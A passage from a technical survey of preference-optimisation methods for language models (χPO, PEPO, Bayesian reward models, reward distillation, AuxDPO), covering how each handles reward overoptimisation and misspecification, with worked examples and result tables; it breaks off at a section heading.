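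The chi-squared divergence from the reference model, by contrast, is $(C^\pi-1)/2$ when that model produced the data. Huang and colleagues add it to the KL divergence in the RLHF objective and then repeat DPO's derivation. Write $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. In DPO the implicit reward is $\beta\log z$. With the combined penalty it becomes

$$\beta\,\phi(z)=\beta\,(z+\log z).$$

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) uses DPO's loss with this change and a limit on the size of the margin. It must keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover their rewards from the policy.

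The table shows the ratio $z$ needed to express a given reward, ignoring the normalising constant.

| Reward | z under DPO | z under χPO |
|---|---|---|
| −5β | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| β | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 5β | 148 | 3.7 |
| 10β | 22,026 | 7.9 |

Both DPO and χPO can make a bad response very unlikely. For a highly rewarded response, $z$ grows exponentially with the reward under DPO but only about linearly under χPO. In the length example, both methods use the same mistaken reward of 2 for the rambling answer. DPO's policy produces that answer 99.8% of the time. With $w=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, χPO's policy produces it 10% of the time and the medium answer 90% of the time.

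The guarantee concerns the average true reward $J$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $n$ the number of comparisons, $R$ the largest possible reward, $V$ a limit on the implicit reward differences and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and that the candidates include the best policy under the combined penalty. The developer must also choose $\beta$ to suit $C^{\pi^\star}$, which is unknown in practice. A choice that doesn't use it gives a weaker bound, with $C^{\pi^\star}$ in place of its square root.

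Huang and colleagues also construct a problem that DPO handles badly. The reference model writes a safe response, with reward 0.5, half the time and each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but only the labels can distinguish them. All other responses have reward 0. With 100 comparisons per dataset, 13% of datasets contain neither rare response, and the fitted reward function may then rank the two in the wrong order. The next table gives the average true reward in that case.

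| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| χPO | 0.47 | 0.39 |

Always writing the safe response would earn 0.5, and the reference model earns about 0.26, so DPO at $\beta=0.1$ makes the model worse. A larger $\beta$ repairs most of the damage here, but in theory DPO still improves very slowly with more data. In an extended version of the problem with $n$ comparisons, DPO's shortfall at the best $\beta$ shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, while χPO's shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 halves $1/\log n$ but divides $1/\sqrt n$ by ten. Adding an SFT term to DPO does not help in this problem, because the theory behind that term requires the set of possible reward functions to contain their averages, and this set does not.

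For a practical test, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives percentage win rates against a baseline, with standard errors over three random seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
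| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting of one epoch and $\beta=0.05$, DPO and χPO perform practically equally. A bad choice of $\beta$ or too many epochs harms χPO much less than DPO. Some of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same $\beta$, since χPO's penalty is stronger at any given value. A developer who tunes DPO and stops early should expect little or no gain from switching. Long training still harms χPO, whose win rate fell by eight points between the second and fourth epochs at $\beta=0.05$.

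### Ensembles of policies

χPO treats responses that are rare under the reference model as uncertain. This makes sense only if the reference model produced the data, and often it did not. UltraFeedback's responses, for example, come from many models, including GPT-4. A response can then be common in the data but rare under the reference model, and χPO will distrust a reward estimate that rests on plenty of labels.

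Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, simulate a problem with three responses. The best response makes up 93% of the data but 0.025% of the reference model's output, and χPO settles on a worse one. Their method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO), finds the best response when it has enough data.

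PEPO divides the preference pairs into $L$ separate subsets and trains one policy on each. The loss is DPO's with a small constant added to the margin, so that each policy needs a slightly smaller reward gap to explain the labels. When generating, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any of the policies gives to a response, then rescales:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\propto\min_{\ell}\;\pi^{\ell}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta^{\ell}(x)}.$$

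The numbers $\zeta^\ell(x)$ put the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale. The result below omits them and is for two policies that disagree about the rambling answer.

| | Short | Medium | Rambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on subset 1 | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| Policy trained on subset 2 | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Average | 7.5% | 70% | 22.5% |
| PEPO | 8% | 85% | 8% |

PEPO's guarantee uses only the single-policy coefficient, and the developer doesn't need to know $\pi_{\text{data}}$. The proof covers the *tabular* case, in which there are finitely many prompts and responses and every response has its own free probability. The bound on the shortfall is proportional to

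$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2}{n}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of prompts and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ different 20-token answers, so the bound says nothing useful about a language model. The theorem also calls for many policies. Even for one prompt with three responses and a 5% chance of failure, it requires $L=19$, whereas the language model experiments use two to four.

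The tabular assumption matters because the method depends on disagreement between policies. In the length example, every subset would lead to roughly the same $w$, so every policy would favour the rambling answer and taking the minimum would not correct this. Policies that share a pretrained network could easily share such a bias. χPO would still limit the rambling answer's probability, because its penalty depends on the reference model's probabilities and does not require disagreement.

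The ensemble's members share one frozen network and differ only in their LoRA matrices, which add 0.5% to 1.5% to the parameter count. For Llama-3.1-8B, four members trained in parallel on four GPUs took 0.90 hours per epoch, compared with 3.61 hours for one model trained on all the data, so the total computation was about the same.

Generating text is the slow part of PEPO. Exact sampling draws a response from one ensemble member and rejects it with a probability that depends on the others. As training continues, the members diverge and rejections become more common. With exact sampling, answering the 805 AlpacaEval 2 questions and judging the answers took about 80 hours on one GPU. Barla and colleagues therefore take the minimum across members token by token in their main experiments, which reduced the time to about 1.25 hours on the same type of GPU. PEPO also does not produce a single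 model that could be trained further, so it suits only the last stage of training.

On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply for every model tested. PEPO's rose and then levelled off when the number of members, $L$, was at least two for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama. With more than two members, the 7-billion-parameter models had lower win rates because each member had less data. The table compares PEPO with two other pessimistic methods, each at its best epoch, in per cent.

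| | PEPO | χPO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

These leads are too large to be evaluation noise, but each result comes from one training run, and the standard errors cover only variation between questions. Barla and colleagues reject early stopping for DPO because the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is a poor one. But developers can instead choose a checkpoint by judging generated answers, as the researchers did for every method in this table.

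### Penalising an uncertain reward

Developers who train a separate reward model can also be pessimistic about its scores. They usually train one set of weights, which is a maximum likelihood estimate, or a MAP estimate if they penalise large weights. Either way, the model gives each response a single score, with no indication of how reliable it is.

A MAP estimate alone doesn't show how uncertain the posterior is. For the coin with the Beta(2,2) prior, one head in two tosses and 500 heads in 1,000 both give a MAP estimate of 0.5, but the posterior standard deviation is 0.19 in the first case and 0.016 in the second.

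Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, keep an approximate posterior over the reward model's LoRA weights. They place a normal prior with mean zero on the weights and find the MAP estimate. A Laplace approximation then replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on that estimate. Its covariance $\Sigma$ is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log-posterior, so directions in which the data say little have a large variance. If $g(x,y)$ is the gradient of a response's reward with respect to the weights, the variance of that reward is approximately

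$$\Lambda(x,y)=g(x,y)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,g(x,y).$$

Yang and colleagues then subtract either $k\sqrt{\Lambda}$ or $k\Lambda$ from the reward, where $k$ sets the strength of the penalty.

To see how this handles the rambling answer, we can give the reward model a second weight, $v$, that affects only that answer and makes its reward $2w+v$. Rewards are relative to the short answer, and $k=1$. With 73 wins for the medium answer in 100 labels, $w$ is about 1 with a standard deviation of 0.23. The labels carry no information about $v$, so it keeps its prior, here a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

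| | MAP reward | Standard deviation | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Rambling | 2.00 | 2.05 | −0.05 |

The MAP estimate ranks the rambling answer first, but the penalty moves it to last. Collecting 100 times as many labels on the short and medium answers would shrink the medium answer's standard deviation to 0.02 but leave the rambling answer's at about 2. Unlike most penalties on a policy, this one distinguishes a lack of relevant labels from a lack of labels overall.

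However, a posterior can only express uncertainty about parameters that the model includes. Without the weight $v$, the rambling answer would have a standard deviation of 0.45 and a penalised reward of 1.55, still the highest of the three.

Yang and colleagues tested their method with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. It labelled the training data for a 70-million-parameter reward model, which then picked the best of up to 12,500 responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. With the MAP reward model, the gold score eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Both penalties reduced this overoptimisation considerably, with perhaps a slight advantage for penalising the variance. In RLHF with an unpenalised reward, a response full of repeated phrases scored 7.1 on the small reward model but −0.9 on the gold one. They tested the penalties only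 for selecting responses, so the results don't show how a policy trained on the penalised reward would compare with DPO.

An *ensemble*, meaning several reward models trained with different random seeds or on different data, gives a cruder measure of uncertainty. One can subtract a multiple of the spread between their scores or use the lowest score. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble also clearly beat a single reward model, though they cite earlier work in which a policy exploited the errors of all the members at once. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a posterior over rewards from a few demonstrations in the prompt, so users can change the preferences the model represents without retraining it.

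### Distilling pessimism into the policy

Fisch and colleagues bring reward models back without reinforcement learning. Like RPO, their *reward distillation* matches the policy's implicit reward gaps to a reward model's, here by minimising a squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_1)-h_\theta(y_2)\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

The pairs need no preference labels, so developers can use as many as they like. A reward model's scores are finite, so the optimal gaps are finite too. If the pairs cover every possible response, the result is the RLHF optimum for that reward model, which reflects any mistakes in the model's scores.

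To allow for mistakes, Fisch and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst case, as in the theory behind the SFT term, but over a set $\mathcal S$ of plausible reward models:

$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal S}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A small set of reward models may not contain a good one. If the set is too varied, any change to the policy will score lower than the reference model under at least one of them, so the policy stays at the reference model.

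They claim that the solution is always the RLHF optimum for one of the reward models in the set, namely the optimum with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. This can fail for a finite set. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two responses, and each of two reward models favours a different one. The reference model's worst-case score is zero, while the optimum for either reward model scores below zero under the other. The claim holds if the set contains all averages of its members, a condition the SFT term also needed.

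In practice, the loss is the distillation loss for whichever reward model the policy currently matches best, plus $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Adding the same KL term directly to DPO gives what Fisch and colleagues call pessimistic DPO. The added term amounts to an SFT term with the reference model's responses as the baseline.

Their main experiment made length a misleading cue. They relabelled a summarisation dataset with an "oracle" reward model, then chose 30,000 training pairs so that the longer summary was preferred anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. They trained the ensemble's five reward models on subsets with different length biases. Distillation, especially the pessimistic kind, performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data. However, the ensemble's designers knew which bias to vary, and developers often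 don't. Reward models that differ only in their random seeds might all have the same length bias.

### What the guarantees assume

PEPO's proof assumes a finite table of responses. χPO allows policies that generalise between responses, but its bound includes the term $\log|\Pi|$, which is huge for a neural network. Both methods need a known upper limit $R$ on the reward, and both bounds grow exponentially with $R$. When Barla and colleagues ran χPO, they set $R$ to 10, which makes the factor $e^{2R}$ about 500 million. $R$ is hard to choose well because human preferences reveal only differences in reward.

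The theorems also describe the exact solution of each optimisation problem, which does not depend on the number of training epochs. In practice, χPO's win rate changed by eight points when Huang and colleagues doubled the number of epochs from two to four. The theory therefore explains why one penalty should be safer than another, but not when to stop training.

Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, preferences can be arbitrary, even circular. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can then have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover one good policy, because knowing that a response beats its rivals also requires data about the rivals.

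### Fresh responses from the policy

Developers can instead collect labels on the responses that the data do not cover. In *on-policy* training, they sample responses from the current policy, have annotators or a reward model compare them, and train the policy on the new labels. A policy's concentrability coefficient is exactly 1 when measured against fresh samples from that policy.

In the length example, only 2% of pairs drawn from the reference model would compare the rambling answer with another one. Once the rambling answer's probability has risen to 12%, about 20% of pairs drawn from the policy would do so. Labelling these pairs would test DPO's extrapolation before the policy has moved far. If the labels showed that the rambling answer was excellent, on-policy training could make use of it, whereas pessimism would only have kept it rare.

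The evidence mostly favours fresh data, though the gain varies. Fisch and colleagues cite several studies in which online methods outperformed offline ones, especially when the base policy rarely produces the best responses. In Lan and colleagues' MaPPO experiments, switching from offline to iterative DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 7 points for Llama-3-8B but by less than 2 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Human labels for every round are slow and expensive, and Huang and colleagues call them impractical in many settings. Most projects instead use a reward model to label the new responses, as Lan and colleagues did. The reward model must score text that may be unlike anything in its training data, so its coverage now limits training, and a penalty for uncertain rewards is useful again. Fresh samples also miss good responses that the policy has almost no chance of writing, so theoretical work on online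 training adds deliberate exploration.

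## What if no policy in the model class fits the preferences?

DPO can fail even with unlimited, correct labels. Its derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some of them. A model class is *misspecified* when none of its members could have generated the data. For example, when a straight line is fitted to a curve, the slope of the best line depends on where along the curve the points lie, and adding more points from the same places doesn't remove that dependence.

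*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) shows that DPO behaves the same way.

### The nearest reward the policy can express

Every policy implies a reward function, $\beta$ times its log-ratios. Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of reward functions that the policies in the class imply, and $r^*$ the true reward function, from which annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. With unlimited labels, DPO selects

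$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{r^*}(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\big),$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times annotators compared the two responses and $p_r$ is the preference probability under reward $r$. Statisticians call this a projection of $r^*$ onto $\mathcal R$.

If $\mathcal R$ contains $r^*$, up to a constant for each prompt, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO must get some preferences wrong, and it gives more weight to the pairs that annotators compared more often.

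### Three responses and one parameter

In Gopalan and colleagues' main example, responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $t$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. The reference model has $t=0$, so each response starts with probability one third.

Raising $t$ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, while response 3 stays midway between them on the log scale. The true rewards do not have this pattern, so no value of $t$ fits all three comparisons.

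| Comparison | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference | Value of t that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus 3 | 1 | βt | 1/β |
| 2 minus 3 | 2 | −βt | −2/β |
| 2 minus 1 | 1 | −2βt | −0.5/β |

If almost all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO settles near $t=1/\beta$. At $\beta=2$ this is 0.5, and the three responses have probabilities of 51%, 19% and 31%. The best response has lost almost half its probability. On a scale that subtracts 1 from every reward, which changes no preference, DPO lowers the mean reward from 1 to 0.88. Later figures in this example use the same scale.

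The result depends entirely on the mix of comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues calculated it for two mixes, and their figures match $\beta=1$.

| Comparisons of 1 and 2 | Of 2 and 3 | Of 1 and 3 | t after DPO | Probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |

The counts here are only relative weights, since each pair has exactly the preference probability that the true rewards imply. The slope of the loss at $t=0$ shows where the result flips. DPO moves the wrong way when

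$$n_{13}>2\,n_{12}+1.65\,n_{23}.$$

When the other two pairs are equally common, the reversal therefore begins once comparisons of 1 and 3 are about 3.6 times as common as either. Exactly at this threshold, DPO stays at the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues mention an earlier example by Shi and colleagues (2025) in which DPO also stays there, but they point out that it relies on a degenerate, symmetric reward function.

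None of the earlier explanations applies here. The labels are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and DPO finds the exact minimum of its loss. Coverage is good, because the reference model generates each response a third of the time. The failure also goes further than likelihood displacement, because the better response becomes less likely and the worse one more likely, so the gap between them moves the wrong way.

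### What two-stage training does differently

With unlimited labels, a flexible reward model recovers the true reward differences from any mix of comparisons that includes at least two of the three pairs. RLHF's second stage then chooses the $t$ that maximises mean reward minus the KL penalty. At $\beta=1$ the optimum is close to $t=-1$, where response 2 has probability 66% and the mean reward is 1.42.

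If the reward model is accurate, the policy that maximises mean reward minus a KL penalty has at least as high a mean reward as the reference model. The penalty is zero for the reference model and positive for any other policy, so another policy can score higher on this objective only if its mean reward is higher. DPO has no such guarantee because it never calculates the policy's mean reward.

RLHF's advantage here depends on the reward model being more flexible than the policy. A reward model that also had to place response 3 midway between the others would learn the same wrong rewards as DPO. In practice, both models are large networks, often built from the same SFT model, so it is hard to say how much more flexible the reward model is.

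*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that the methods differ under another kind of misspecification, in which a share $\gamma$ of the labels are random. It argues that DPO's error grows in proportion to $\gamma$, while RLHF's is only of order $\gamma^2$ if the reward model is rich enough. This assumes that the class of reward models contains one within order $\gamma^2$ of the truth, but training may not find that model. If 80% of people prefer a response and 20% of labels are random, the response wins 74% of recorded comparisons. A flexible reward model fitted by maximum likelihood will learn 74%, just as DPO does, because extra flexibility doesn't help identify which labels were random.

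### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, keeps DPO's single stage but adds an adjustable number $\delta$ for each response. The number helps to explain the labels without changing the policy. The idea comes from studying RLHF when $\beta$ is large, so that the policy moves only slightly. Write $g(x,y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely. For small changes, the RLHF optimum is

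$$\theta^*\approx\theta_0+\frac1\beta F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r^*(x,y)\,g(x,y)\big],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the reference model's parameters and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. This is one step of the natural policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning.

The rewards affect the result only through the expectation on the right. Two reward functions therefore lead to the same policy if their difference $\delta$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta g]=0$. Such differences form the *null space*, and AuxDPO lets $\delta$ vary only within it.

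In the example, $g$ is $+1$ for response 1, $-1$ for response 2 and 0 for response 3. The expectation is then one third of $r_1-r_2$, so the null space contains every $\delta$ that treats responses 1 and 2 equally. At $\beta=1$, the true rewards split exactly into a part that the policy can express and a part in the null space:

$$(1,\,2,\,0)=(-0.5,\;0.5,\;0)+(1.5,\;1.5,\;0).$$

With $t=-0.5$ and these auxiliary numbers, all three comparisons fit perfectly, so their counts no longer matter. The mean reward is 1.20 under either mix.

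The exact RLHF optimum at $\beta=1$ was close to $t=-1$, so AuxDPO goes only half as far. At $\beta=10$ the two results agree to within about 5%. The approximation errs towards moving too little in this example, but language model training is often far outside the range where it is accurate. At $\beta=0.1$, for example, fitting a 90% preference moves the log-ratios of the two responses 22 nats apart.

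For a dataset of $n$ pairs, AuxDPO replaces the exact constraint with a penalty:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\text{margin}_i+\delta_{w,i}-\delta_{l,i}\big)+\lambda\,\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\delta_{w,i}\,g_{w,i}+\delta_{l,i}\,g_{l,i}\big)\Big\|^2.$$

The penalty brings back some of the dependence on sampling that the method is meant to remove, because it averages over the responses in the dataset, while the theory averages over responses from the reference model. With 5, 5 and 50 comparisons, responses 1 and 3 each appear 55 times and response 2 only 10 times. The penalty then vanishes when $55\delta_1=10\delta_2$ instead of when $\delta_1=\delta_2$. With that constraint, every value of $t$ can fit the labels perfectly, so the data no longer determine the policy. AuxDPO's guarantee therefore requires either responses from the reference model, which UltraFeedback does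 not provide, or a correction for how the responses were sampled.

### Results on language models

Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their most useful test is on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, because they scored the answers that the 8-billion-parameter model generated. They trained this model either on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general preferences, or on MMLU-Pro itself, using correct answers as the chosen responses and holding out 20% of the questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

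| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.37 | 25.37 |
| DPO | 27.06 | 46.60 |
| IPO | 31.73 | 47.17 |
| DPO-Positive | 32.64 | 48.25 |
| AuxDPO | 39.26 | 51.95 |

The paper gives no error bars for these figures. The sampling error on one score is about 0.4 points if a model answered all 12,000 questions, and about 1 point for the models trained on MMLU-Pro, which were scored on roughly 2,400 held-out questions. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects the paper lists, including history and law, while training with AuxDPO raised it in all ten.

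It is harder to say what improved. Before training, the model scored 10.2% on engineering questions, about what guessing would give. After AuxDPO on UltraFeedback, it scored 32.2%. The model is unlikely to have learned that much engineering from general preferences. It may have learned to reason before answering, or to state its answer in a form that could be scored. A method could produce either change without bringing the policy closer to the RLHF optimum.

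For all three models, the paper also reports how often the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. It gives these results as percentage changes from the base model, which makes the gains look larger than they would in percentage points. The MMLU-Pro gains for the 8-billion-parameter model are all whole multiples of 1/49, which suggests that the base model ranked 49% of the pairs correctly, roughly chance, and that Gopalan and colleagues rounded accuracies to whole percentages. If so, the reported gains of 8.16% for DPO and 14.28% for AuxDPO after UltraFeedback training correspond to accuracies of 53% and 56%.

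This measure sometimes ranks the methods differently. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, DPO-Positive gains slightly less than DPO on MMLU-Pro (6.12% against 8.16%), although DPO-Positive was well ahead of DPO on generated answers. IPO beats AuxDPO in one case, when the 1-billion-parameter model is trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro (14.58% against 12.52%). The smallest model's results best match the theory's warning. After UltraFeedback training, DPO left it 8.16% less accurate than the base model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses, while AuxDPO improved it by 18.36%.

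AuxDPO also takes more memory to run, using about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs compared with about 29 GiB for DPO.

### Is a large network short of capacity?

An experiment that varied the number of trainable parameters is the most direct test of the theory. If a lack of flexibility causes the problem, AuxDPO should help most when training can change little of the network. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer, or small LoRA matrices within it. But AuxDPO also did better than DPO when they trained every parameter, which is harder to explain by a lack of flexibility.

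The constraint on $\delta$ involves one direction $g$ for each response in the training data. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs, so there are about 680,000 directions in a space with 8 billion dimensions. Unless these directions are linearly dependent, which is very unlikely, the only $\delta$ that satisfies the constraint exactly is zero, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. For the same reason, a small change to the parameters could, in principle, produce any pattern of small implicit rewards on the training responses. So the policy class is probably not misspecified for the training pairs, even though it is for the space of all texts.

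The theory is still relevant. Similar responses have similar directions, so a short training run may behave as though the network had far fewer parameters. The network must also extrapolate from the training pairs to everything else it might write, and the mix of pairs affects how it does so. But the projection result assumes unlimited labels on a fixed set of comparisons and does not describe this extrapolation.

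In the training code, $\delta$ stays away from zero because the objective gives a small bonus for larger values, with each value capped at 1. Since $\delta$ helps fit the labels, it can reduce the gradient on the policy. In the main version of the loss, the two $\delta$ values for a pair can together add as much as 2 to the margin, which would lower DPO's initial gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.12. AuxDPO might therefore help partly by making smaller updates to the policy. In another version, $\beta$ multiplies $\delta$, so this effect would be slight when $\beta$ is small.

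The penalty seems to help. For the 1-billion-parameter model trained and tested on MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO's gain over the base model was 45.8% at $\lambda=1$ but 39.3% at $\lambda=0.01$, slightly below DPO's 39.6%. So adding nearly unconstrained offsets doesn't help. Running DPO with random, fixed offsets of the same size would show whether the null space itself matters.

### When preferences do not follow rewards

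A fully flexible policy can also fit badly if no reward function explains the preferences. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this case in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, mainly for IPO, which rewards each response for its average win rate against the responses in the data. Changing how those responses are sampled therefore changes what each response is compared against.

Suppose response A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. Most people would call A the best because it beats each of the others more often than not.

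| Share of A, B and C in the data | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 53.3% | 63.3% | 33.3% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 41.5% |

When A, B and C are sampled equally, B ranks first because it beats C so heavily. If most responses in the data are A, A ranks first. The win rates include comparisons of a response with itself, which count as 50%. With independently drawn pairs, DPO gives the same orderings as IPO.

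Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank such a winner first for every set of preferences that has one. For any particular set with a winner, some distribution makes IPO rank it first, and that distribution can be a reasonable one that samples good responses more often. But for some preferences with a consistent order, no sampling distribution makes IPO reproduce the full ranking.

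IPO gets the order right under any sampling distribution if preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that when people prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as clearly as they prefer A to B or B to C. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the preferences are Bradley–Terry, but sampling still reverses the order because the policy is restricted.

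### Which regularisers could help?

The table compares the remedies on the three-response example, using 5, 5 and 50 comparisons and $\beta=1$. The figures for DPO, IPO, DPO-Positive and AuxDPO come from Gopalan and colleagues, and the others follow from the same formulas.

| Method | t | Probability of the best response | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.40 | 21% | 0.90 |
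| Label smoothing, e = 0.1 | 0.32 | 23% | 0.91 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 30% | 0.97 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.10 | 30% | 0.97 |
| DPO with SFT term, α = 1 | 0.68 | 15% | 0.86 |
| Distilling the true rewards, same pairs | 0.40 | 21% | 0.90 |
| Distilling the true rewards, pairs from the reference model | −0.50 | 51% | 1.20 |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 51% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −1.00 | 66% | 1.42 |

Label smoothing and IPO only reduce how far the policy moves in the wrong direction. At $t=0$, both losses slope the same way as DPO's, so the direction of movement reverses at exactly the same mix of comparisons. A KL penalty can't change the direction either, because it is flat at the reference model. The same is true of any other penalty that is smallest there. DPO-Positive doesn't correct the direction either, because its penalty on chosen responses that lose probability opposes movement both ways.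 In this example, a penalty strength above about 1.8 would stop the policy from moving at all.

These methods still limit the damage, which a developer who suspects misspecification might reasonably want. But they also shrink the improvement when the mix of comparisons is favourable. With 10 comparisons of each pair, IPO raises the mean reward to only 1.03, whereas DPO raises it to 1.17.

An SFT term on the chosen responses makes the reversal worse by training the policy to imitate response 1. Annotators chose that response most often only because they so often compared it with the worst one.

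A prior whose influence fades as labels accumulate doesn't solve the problem either. A prior on $t$ that favoured negative values would help while labels were few, but enough labels would bring the estimate back to 0.40. The posterior would then be narrow around that value, so a penalty for uncertainty would have little effect. Models trained on separate subsets of the data would also give estimates close to 0.40.

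Even with the true rewards, reward distillation gives the same $t=0.40$ as DPO when it uses the same pairs, because the policy still can't express those rewards and the pairs still give most weight to the comparison of 1 and 3. But distillation needs no preference labels, so a developer can choose other pairs. Pairs drawn independently from the reference model give $t=-0.5$, the same as AuxDPO.

Fresh pairs from the current policy do better still. Let $\Delta r$ be the reward difference between two such responses, $\Delta h_\theta$ the difference between their log-ratios, and $J$ the RLHF objective. If we treat the sampled pairs as fixed when differentiating, then

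$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta r-\beta\,\Delta h_\theta)^2\big]=-4\beta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta).$$

Each distillation step therefore follows the RLHF gradient exactly, whatever the policy class, and in the example the steps lead to $t=-1$. DPO on fresh pairs, with new preference labels instead of known rewards, comes close, at about $t=-0.87$. On-policy data therefore does more than improve coverage, because the policy's own output determines how much each comparison counts.

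Equal numbers of comparisons are not always the best target. Suppose the reference model starts at $t=2$, where it writes response 1 87% of the time, response 3 12% and response 2 only 2%. With equal counts, DPO lowers the mean reward from 0.90 to 0.87, because it moves probability from response 1 mostly to response 3. If the pairs occur in the proportions that the reference model would produce, the mean reward rises to 0.93. Neither run finds the best response, which the reference model almost never writes.

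Repeated rounds of on-policy training carry their own risk when preferences are not Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues analyse training in which each policy generates the next round's responses and serves as its reference model. If the updates are too aggressive, the policy can oscillate indefinitely when preferences are circular, or collapse onto a few responses when preferences are strongly transitive. They find similar behaviour for DPO and identify settings under which IPO converges.

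## Do these methods beat a well-tuned DPO?

The people who proposed each new method reported most of the gains over DPO described so far, and they had more reason to tune their own loss than the baseline. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with seven other losses without proposing a new method. After tuning, three of the seven did about as well as DPO. The other four did worse on the larger models and about as well on the smallest.

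### Comparisons by outsiders

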